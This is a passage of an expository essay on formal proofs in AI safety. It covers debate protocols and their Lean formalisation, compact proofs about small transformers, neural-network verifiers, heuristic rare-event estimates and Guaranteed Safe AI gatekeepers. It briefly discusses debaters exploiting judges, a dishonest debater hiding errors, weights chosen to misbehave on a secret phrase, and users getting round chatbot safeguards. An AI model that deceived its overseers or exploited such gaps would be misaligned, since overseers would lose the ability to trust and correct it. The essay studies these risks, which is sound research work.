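An honest B catches large lies almost every time. A dishonest A could instead tell a tiny lie in every round and hope that they add up. The proof treats such a debate as an honest run of M with a slightly different oracle O′, whose probabilities are the ones A stated. These differ from O's by less than 1/d, so by the Lipschitz condition the chance that M outputs 1 changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. If the right answer is no, A wins with probability at most

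1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The last two terms allow for unlucky samples. If the right answer is yes, a similar calculation shows that an honest A wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.63, which is more than 3/5.

### The Lean files

Irving announced the formalisation in November 2023. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem "fairly simple", and the paper says the main purpose was to learn Lean 4. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page in Lean's package index, lists seven files:

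| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `Prob/Defs.lean` | probability distributions with finitely many outcomes |
| `Comp/Defs.lean` | random computations that can consult oracles |
| `Comp/Oracle.lean` | the model of computation and the Lipschitz condition |
| `Debate/Protocol.lean` | the protocol, the honest players and the definition of correctness |
| `Debate/Correct.lean` | the final correctness theorems |
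| `Debate/Details.lean` | the details of the proof |
| `Debate/Cost.lean` | the number of oracle queries each player makes |

Irving wrote his own probability distributions because Mathlib's more general ones would have required extra proofs that averages exist. In `Comp/Defs.lean`, a computation either returns a result, draws a random value and continues, or asks an oracle a question and continues in one of two ways. Because the oracle is not part of the computation, it is possible to count the questions. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip `Details.lean`, but has to read the definitions to know what the theorem means.

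Nobody seems to have published a de Bruijn factor for this proof, or the file sizes needed to calculate one. *LeanAgent* (2024) counts 68,853 theorems in the project, but that includes imported ones, so nearly all must come from Mathlib. The informal proof takes about five pages, or 200 lines at 40 lines a page. With the factors of 4 to 25 reported for Landau's textbook and the Isabelle papers, the Lean proof would be 800 to 5,000 lines long. Theorems about interactive proofs can take far more. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports 126,367 lines, completed in 110 days.

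### Where the Lean version departs from the paper

The project focuses on correctness. It counts only oracle queries as time, so it does not check the paper's bounds on total running time, and it does not model memory. It also takes random numbers from a trusted outside source, so Lean has not checked the trick of generating them by adding two numbers.

Some differences between the paper and the Lean proof are minor. The Lean theorem gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness. Irving explained that both are probabilities of success, so a soundness of 3/5 means that an honest B wins at least three times in five. This is equivalent to the paper's bound, under which A wins at most two times in five. The constants differ too, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust Lean's. This is sensible, since one exponent in the paper's proof has 48 where its own formula gives 192, although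 the conclusion still holds.

The Lipschitz condition also differs. The paper's definition covers every input at once, while the Lean version fixes the input and varies only O′. The Lean condition is a weaker requirement on M, so the README describes the resulting theorem as slightly stronger.

A more important difference concerns repeated questions. The paper's proof replaces O's answer to a question with the probability that A stated, which works only if A cannot state different probabilities for the same question. Suppose M asks one question two million times, and people are evenly split on it. M outputs 1 if the odd-numbered answers contain at least 500 more yeses than the even-numbered ones. This happens about 24 per cent of the time, so the right answer is no. M is 1-Lipschitz, because switching to another oracle affects the odd and even answers equally and so changes the result little.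 But A can state 50.2 per cent in odd rounds and 49.8 per cent in even ones, which no single oracle O′ can match. B challenges only errors of about 1/300 or more, so it challenges neither. The odd-numbered answers then contain about 4,000 more yeses on average than the even-numbered ones, and A almost always wins.

The protocol as printed therefore fails for this M, but the Lean version avoids the problem. In the code Irving posted, each player receives the whole list of bits so far. The list grows by one bit each round, so no question repeats, and O′ can treat odd and even rounds differently. K must then be more than 1,000 for M, so the theorem no longer implies that a protocol designed for K = 1 will work. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, Lean has checked a somewhat different argument from the one in the paper, and here the difference affects whether the theorem is true.

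### What the theorem leaves to the judge and to training

Lean can settle whether an honest debater has a winning strategy under the stated rules, but not whether real judges behave like the oracle O. O's answer depends only on the question, whereas a skilful debater can mislead a real person. People may also share a bias. In the comments on a later forum post, Irving notes that many organisations plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. If most raters wrongly approve of a scheme, O approves of it too, and the honest debater must defend that verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where judges are wrong about some of the questions.

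The theorem also assumes that an honest debater can predict human answers accurately and can write out an argument that people could in principle check step by step. Even then, it shows only that a winning strategy exists. Training two models to beat each other is meant to lead them to that strategy, but the theorem does not cover training. A model could instead learn tricks that work against the judges used in training.

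Once the model is in use, the plan is to run debates without human judges and to trust A's output unless B objects. The theorem's guarantee depends on B raising challenges and a judge settling them. If the trained B misses a mistake, the proof is still valid, but the user gets a wrong answer.

Experiments with language models give some idea of how large this gap is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat simpler methods when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. With ten candidates, accuracy rose by 20 to 40 per cent, but in some cases the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Longer debates were less vulnerable to this. An oracle with fixed answers cannot be exploited in this way, so the theorem does not cover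 the problem.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater who follows the rules and argues truthfully can still reveal information it should have kept private.

### Debating without writing everything out

In the 2024 protocol, A has to spell out its entire argument. Repeatedly splitting a claim into a few smaller ones and letting B pick one to dispute would be less work for A, but it would let a dishonest A hide a mistake where neither side can find it. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

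In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have B estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so B no longer has to find the mistake. A then picks a claim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which, B can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim A picks, B is probably off by only one percentage point, so A gains almost nothing. In equilibrium, A answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the size of the errors that its arguments must withstand.

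This relaxes the demand for a complete written argument but adds several assumptions:

- **Stability:** small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must have only a small effect on the main one.
- **Knowledge:** an honest A must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and B must know roughly what A knows.
- **Averages:** the guarantee covers most questions from a given distribution, whereas the 2024 theorem covers each question separately.

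Stability is a strong requirement. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes, who described the hidden-mistake problem in 2020, notes that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She does not think the protocol should change people's minds much about how serious that problem is. Without stability, a dishonest A still gains little on average, but an honest A may lose as well. One remedy is to gather many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and take a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check.

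The proof shows that a small enough B exists, but not that training would find it. The proof constructs B's strategy by a standard optimisation method, but the paper says this procedure "cannot be run" because every step needs the correct answers, so training would have to find B some other way.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages while keeping the same class of stable problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and A says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so A is lying about at least 17 of the 66, and B has about a one in four chance of finding a lie by checking one at random. If A says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the answer, and B's chance may be as low as 1 in 50. The protocol therefore lets B win at once by showing that A's argument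 is too sensitive. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box.

### Doing without the second debater

Every version of debate relies on one debater to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi object in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that this may be unrealistic, and that it may also be unrealistic to assume the two debaters are equally capable. The honesty objection applies to both the 2024 theorem and the 2025 protocol. The capability objection applies to the protocol but not to the theorem, which allows a dishonest debater unlimited computing power.

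Their protocols use a single AI system that nobody has to trust. In one, the system fixes its list of questions and answers in advance by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It then proves that these answers lead to its conclusion, and the verifier checks a random sample of them against the real oracle. If more than 1 per cent of the answers are false, a sample of 200 has a less than 14 per cent chance of including no false answers, and repeating the check lowers that risk.

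In exchange, the computation must be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the oracle's answers never changes the result. This condition resembles stability and also excludes arguments that fail if one step is wrong. Another protocol drops the condition but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, which suits a database better than human judgement. Some versions also assume that a cheating system cannot break the cryptography. The verifier must also have a description of the computation, so the method doesn't cover tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

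*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids cryptography by restoring the AI system to an earlier saved state between questions, so that it cannot adapt its answers to what the verifier has already asked. The method still needs a robust computation, and it fails if the system can store notes somewhere the verifier does not reset. In a small test, the verifier typically needed about 76 oracle answers, even for a computation that uses 67 million. The oracle was an image classifier, so the test gives little evidence about human judges.

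*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if an honest B can run efficiently, one can turn the debate into a single-system protocol with the same guarantees.

None of these later protocols seems to have a published formalisation. Irving apparently used Lean while working on the 2025 proof, since he and his coauthors thank it in the acknowledgements for "refusing to buy the middle author's incomplete understandings" of earlier versions. For the protocol of Li and colleagues, the proof that an honest B catches a lie often enough takes about a page, so length is unlikely to be the obstacle to formalising it. The single-system protocols would take more work to formalise, because their proofs rely on earlier results about cryptography and error-correcting codes.

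## Small neural networks and the length of proofs about them

The debate theorem shows that an honest debater can win, but not that a trained model will play honestly. Showing that would require a proof about the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. There is no informal proof to start from. seL4's developers had reasons for their code, even though they never wrote them up as a proof, but nobody has such reasons for a network's weights, because training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce errors. The de Bruijn factor is therefore undefined, since calculating it means dividing by the length of an informal proof.

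In principle, running the network on every input and recording the results always gives a formal proof. With v possible tokens and inputs of k tokens, this takes vᵏ runs. For 64 tokens and inputs of length 4, that is 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs, which a computer can manage. For the same 64 tokens and inputs of length 20, it is about 1.3 × 10³⁶. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens, it is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

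### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs about small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 of them to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs. They then proved lower bounds on this accuracy using mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

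Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations. A program that always returned "at least 0 per cent" would be correct and very short, so a proof's length means little without the accuracy it guarantees. They compared 102 strategies, including these four:

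| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it checks every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| How the network combines its parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the greater weight it gives to larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cheaper error estimates | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second strategy is about four million times shorter than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But a guarantee of 95.3 per cent still allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, which would be far too many if a wrong answer were dangerous.

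Like Hales's 1998 proof, these proofs combine a written argument with a long calculation. Gross and colleagues give the general arguments in ordinary mathematics, some of them only in outline. They also reason about exact real numbers, although the networks run on rounded ones. They leave that gap to future work.

### How an explanation replaces cases

The network takes a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 5, 60, 12, 58, the 60 has about 3.4² ≈ 12 times the weight of the 58, and the other two hardly count, so the 60 gets about 92 per cent of the total. Each number's contribution mainly raises the score of that same number as the answer, so the network outputs 60. (Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences have a maximum that small.)

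The second strategy in the table uses the averaging. Two different smaller numbers together can't do more harm than the worse of them would do alone. Checking simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30 is therefore enough to cover 10, 20, 50, 30. The simpler sequences contain the maximum, the last number and at most one other number. The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position. Going by the loops in the published algorithm, this leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million for sequences of length 4, and about 1.6 million instead of 1.3 × 10³⁶ for sequences of length 20.

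The third strategy also uses the weights, so that it no longer has to go through the possible values of the other number. In one of the models, the maximum's own contribution usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. A smaller number's contribution can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points, but it counts for less the smaller the number is:

- 1 below the maximum: 43 / 3.4 ≈ 13 points
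- 3 below: 43 / 3.4³ ≈ 1.1 points
- 4 below: 43 / 3.4⁴ ≈ 0.3 points

If the other numbers are all at least 3 below the maximum, the proof can usually assume the worst case for them, whichever numbers they are. If one of them is just below the maximum, the worst case exceeds the lead of 7, and the strategy counts the sequence as wrong even though the network usually gets it right. In this model, the strategy counts about 7 per cent of sequences as wrong for this reason.

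Assuming the worst case for each of several quantities separately weakens the guarantee further. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The score is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−10) = −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy of the third strategy falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

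### Where small errors add up

The network calculates the numbers' weights from scores, which it gets by multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). The product consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this pattern is about 500 times as strong as the next one. A proof can save work by calculating only the strongest patterns, but it must then establish a limit on the size of everything it left out.

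What they left out is harmless. It changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, while raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7. The difficulty is to prove this without multiplying out the matrices:

| How one bounds the error | Bound | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best shortcut | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound each matrix by the most it can stretch any vector | 43 | 6 |
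| Shortcut whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of weights | 97 | 14 |
| Bound each matrix by the overall size of its entries | 2,732 | 390 |

The last bound is useless, since the numbers only run from 0 to 63. The bound of 43 comes from multiplying worst cases. The leftover parts of the four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to roughly 30, and comparing two scores adds a factor of √2. The error could only be that large if successive matrices stretched the same direction most. They don't, but the researchers found no way to prove this with little computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

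### Does understanding shorten proofs?

Gross and colleagues measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the values it looks up in the network instead of deriving them from an explanation. Checking every input leaves about a billion values unexplained, the second strategy about 16,000, and the shortest proofs 4,000 to 8,000. So the strategies that use more understanding give shorter proofs overall. The pattern is less clear among the shortest proofs, where some that leave 4,000 values unexplained take more operations than others that leave 8,000.

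The shortest proofs gave the weakest guarantees, so more understanding did not generally mean a better guarantee. But among proof strategies of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, however researchers arrived at them, on the grounds that a good explanation should give a short proof with a tight bound.

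Usually the reasons are already known, as Landau's were when Van Benthem Jutting expanded them. Here researchers have to find the reasons first, and wherever they can't, they have to go back to calculating or accept a weaker bound.

### Longer inputs and larger networks

The same strategies work for longer inputs. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, the second strategy guarantees 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes. Checking every input would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

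According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a 2025 follow-up by Wilson Wu and others extended the method to networks that learn group operations, such as adding hours on a clock face. A more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

In both projects people had to devise the proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a general recipe that uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity at many layers as a combination of features. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning. The proof follows the features through the network and keeps track of the error. If εₗ is the error after layer l, then

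εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which layer l can magnify an error and δₗ is the new error from that layer. If every K is 2 and every δ is 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error from a single layer.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters (weights and similar numbers) that writes children's stories. They got a meaningful bound for individual layers of one type, but for the whole model the errors were too large for the bound to be useful. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The recipe removes some of the manual work, but it has not yet produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

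### What automatic verifiers can handle

Automatic verifiers try to prove that a network has a given property or to find a counterexample, without first explaining how the network works. Many go through the network layer by layer, using a method like the interval arithmetic in Hales's proof.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest comparison of these tools. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks, including these:

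| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | the turn advice satisfies ten rules |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | a region around a sentence's paraphrases is all in the right class |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 does not change the label |
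| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | the picture shows an obstacle at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changing some or all of the pixels slightly does not change the label |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and some VGGNet-16 problems change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are closest in design to language models, and their makers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

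Many of the properties are local, meaning they concern small changes to one input. A proof that a network gives a photograph of a stop sign the same label after slight changes doesn't cover a different photograph. The aircraft and control-system properties cover much larger regions of the input space, but those networks have at most six inputs.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a safety check on a chatbot. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the verified region.

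Even networks designed for verification can be too hard for current tools to verify. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of all the problems and on 14 per cent of those for the hardest network. That network classified 85 per cent of the images correctly, but its classification was both correct and proved robust for only 60 per cent.

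The verifiers can also be wrong. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false claim to have proved a property may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one, and two benchmarks test the tools on problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. This is a practical concern because the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant.

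### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic arguments as one way to deal with accumulating errors. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights and treats the unexplained parts as random instead of assuming the worst case. For example, if 100 errors are each +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, but if the signs are independent, the total is typically about 10.

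In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies such arguments, tested the idea on simple networks with random weights. The usual way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs is to run it on many inputs and average the results. The researchers instead calculated the mean and spread of the values in each layer, and how the values vary together, from the same statistics for the layer before. For more accuracy, they added cumulants, finer statistics that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

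For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

For safety, the method's main appeal is that it can estimate the probabilities of rare events. Suppose a network does something harmful on one input in 570,000. A test on 5,695 random inputs has a 99 per cent chance of missing the harmful behaviour. With about as much computing as that test, the method estimated probabilities this small with a typical error of under 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues hope that developers could eventually train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs during training.

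The tradeoff is a loss of certainty about the particular network. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds their method's average error over all random choices of weights, but the estimate for a given network could still be far off. A proof assistant could check the theorem and the arithmetic, but that would not show that the given network is typical.

Trained networks are not typical in this sense, because training selects weights for what they do. Someone could also choose weights so that a network misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase. Treating the unexplained part of that network as random would hide the misbehavior. Wu and colleagues list both cases as open problems and expect that solving them will require information about how the weights were produced.

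The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues draw theirs from a normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages people send to a chatbot. An attacker also doesn't choose messages at random. If a coding agent leaks customer records on one message in ten billion, the risk from ordinary use may be acceptable, but an attacker may search for that message and send it repeatedly.

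Heuristic estimates therefore look more like a replacement for testing than for proof. Developers now rely on testing for models too large for any known proof about their weights, and an estimate that could detect rare failures would be a real improvement. But it would not support a claim that a model never does something. To support that claim, a developer might do better to verify each of the model's outputs, as proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest, without explaining the weights.

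## Guaranteed Safe AI and proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's effects on the world will stay within set limits, even if nobody understands its weights. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a failure. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

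### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The approach has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that establishes, by a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

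Formally, a world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainties have no known probability. If nobody can say whether the chance of rain is 10 or 60 per cent, the model can include both values, and the proof has to work for both. The specification assigns each pairing of an AI system and a world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the number is in a permitted range.

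In the gatekeeper version, the AI system proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. A small trusted program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and lets the action take effect only if the proof is valid. Because of this check, nobody has to prove anything about the AI system itself, which can be unreliable or even hostile.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives three levels for each.

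| Component | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

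A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Only level 10 limits the length of a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues say level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people then only have to understand the proof checker.

### A truck on a wet floor

Suppose an AI system drives a truck along a straight warehouse aisle towards a painted line, and people work beyond the line.

**World model.** The state is the truck's distance d to the line, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. Each second, the AI system proposes an acceleration a between −4 and 2 m/s² that does not make the truck reverse. One second later, the distance is d − v − a/2 and the speed is v + a. If the truck brakes fully instead, it slows by at least 4 m/s every second, so it needs at most v²/8 metres to stop.

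**Specification.** The truck never crosses the line, so d ≥ 0 at all times.

**Gatekeeper.** It accepts a proposal only with a proof that the truck could still stop in time afterwards:

(v + a)²/8 ≤ d − v − a/2.

Without a valid proof, it brakes fully for one second.

**Theorem.** If v²/8 ≤ d at the start, the truck never crosses the line, whatever the AI system proposes.

To prove this, call d − v²/8 the margin. It is the distance that would be left if the truck braked to a stop now. At the start it is at least 0. If the gatekeeper accepts a proposal, the margin is at least 0 a second later, because the proof established exactly that. If the truck loses 4 m/s by braking, the margin stays the same:

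(d − v + 2) − (v − 4)²/8 = d − v²/8.

Harder braking only increases the margin, and if the truck stops before the second is over, the distance left is at least the old margin. So the margin never falls below 0. Since d is at least as large as the margin and the truck never reverses, the truck never crosses the line. Lean's `ring` tactic proves the equation above with a single word, and the rest of the formal proof would also be short.

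Suppose the truck is 18 metres from the line at 8 m/s, and the AI system proposes to keep going at that speed for another second. The truck would then be 10 metres away and need 8 metres to stop, so the gatekeeper accepts. A second later, the AI system proposes the same thing. This would leave the truck 2 metres from the line, still needing 8 to stop, so no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper brakes. The truck stops 2 metres before the line.

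Suppose someone has spilled water, and the brakes slow the truck by only 2 m/s every second. The truck now needs 16 metres to stop instead of 8, but the gatekeeper still waits until it is 10 metres from the line before braking. The truck crosses the line at almost 5 m/s and stops 6 metres beyond it. The theorem is still true and its proof is still valid. But the theorem covers only trucks that slow by at least 4 m/s every second, so checking the proof with more kernels would not detect the problem.

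One remedy is a more cautious world model that assumes wet-floor braking everywhere. The truck would then stop in time, but the highest speed allowed 10 metres from the line would fall from 8.9 to 6.3 m/s. Oil might be more slippery than water, so somebody still has to decide how slippery a floor to allow for.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that compares observations with the world model, and a backup system that takes over when the two don't match. Here the monitor would detect the problem too late, because the truck behaves normally until it brakes, and the backup would have to use the same brakes. A brief brake test at the start of each aisle would help, but the designers would have to think of including it.

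They also suggest quantifying errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per second, this lower bound is 97 per cent for an eight-hour shift, but less than 0.1 per cent for a year of 250 shifts. The real risk may be much lower, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. The proof does not supply ε, which someone would have to estimate by observing floors and brakes.

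### Can anyone write down enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove that an action is safe. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering uses tested models based on those laws.

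In practice, engineers work out a truck's braking distance by measuring how well its tyres grip, rather than deriving it from particle physics. That is enough because they can also choose the tyres, the floor and the top speed to suit a simple model. Omohundro makes this point in the stronger part of his reply, where he argues that we don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design systems whose safety is provable. That works for machines, but we can't redesign the human body to make it easier to model.

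The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows the difference. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that such machines should come with safety proofs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, takes this to mean proving that a piece of DNA is safe for humans. He says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant a simpler proof, that the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

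A proof of that kind looks feasible because it is about a machine and a list. But the board then has to decide without a proof which sequences are harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is more ambitious. In one of its examples, an AI agent verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Omohundro's reply does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection to that example.

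Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a range of possible actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but it can rule out almost everything the system might do. For example, if the model allows a worker to step in front of the truck at any moment, the truck can be proved safe only if it stays still.

They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build accurate world models. This argument is weak because an AI system only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a gatekeeper's model has to be right about every plan the gatekeeper might approve.

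### Writing down what counts as harm

The truck's specification is easy to write because it uses a line on the floor as a proxy for safety. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues say that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

The definition of harm depends on the default, which someone has to choose. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver on a 40-minute route when a 30-minute one was available. The app has harmed the driver if the default is 35 minutes, but not if it is 45. A proof assistant can apply either default but can't determine which is right.

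Harm to other people's systems is hard to specify even for software, where a model can be exact. Proving that a program withstands attacks requires a model of that program, but proving that it will not damage any other program on the internet would require models of all of them, including their undiscovered flaws.

### Starting conditions, and proofs that do not carry over

Dickson's second objection is that we often lack good data on the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a problem even with perfect physics. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physical laws alone. They propose to infer such facts from observations and to allow a wide margin for error. The presence of water on the warehouse floor is another such fact. AI systems may help to collect and analyse the data, but they can't obtain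 it by getting better at writing proofs.

He also objects that guarantees do not carry over from one physical system to another. A proof about one truck doesn't cover a second truck with worn brakes, or the first truck after a mechanic has changed its tyres, so someone has to keep inspecting each truck.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two partial answers. Operators can approve a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Engineers can also build hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, so other devices stop trusting it. Both would help if someone altered the truck, but neither would detect the water.

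The problem also arises when no one has changed anything, because an outsider may not know which system a proof is about. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of a British research programme, lists this among the open problems. A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

### Weights, and gaps between a proof and reality

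Hatfield-Dodds's first objection is that the weights of AI models are impossible to reason about in practice. Even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but he says the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the model that actually runs.

The gatekeeper version avoids this objection because its proof doesn't depend on the model's weights. The theorem about the truck would hold whether the gatekeeper was checking the output of a language model, a random number generator or a saboteur. The objection still applies to proposals to prove things about a large model directly. The 2026 verification competition gives no reason to think this has changed, since its networks closest in design to language models had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

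He also describes four levels at which one can talk about a system, with a gap between each level and the next. In the warehouse, they would look like this:

| Level | In the warehouse | What could go wrong before the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Property | nobody gets hurt | someone leans across the line |
| Specification | the truck never crosses the line | the code measures the distance from the rear bumper |
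| Implementation | the gatekeeper's code | the floor is wet |
| Reality | the truck in the aisle | |

A proof assistant can check a proof that an implementation meets its specification, as it did for seL4. Most of the bugs that researchers found in other verified systems came from specifications that didn't match what was intended, or from wrong assumptions about the environment the implementation ran in.

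Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people worked on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

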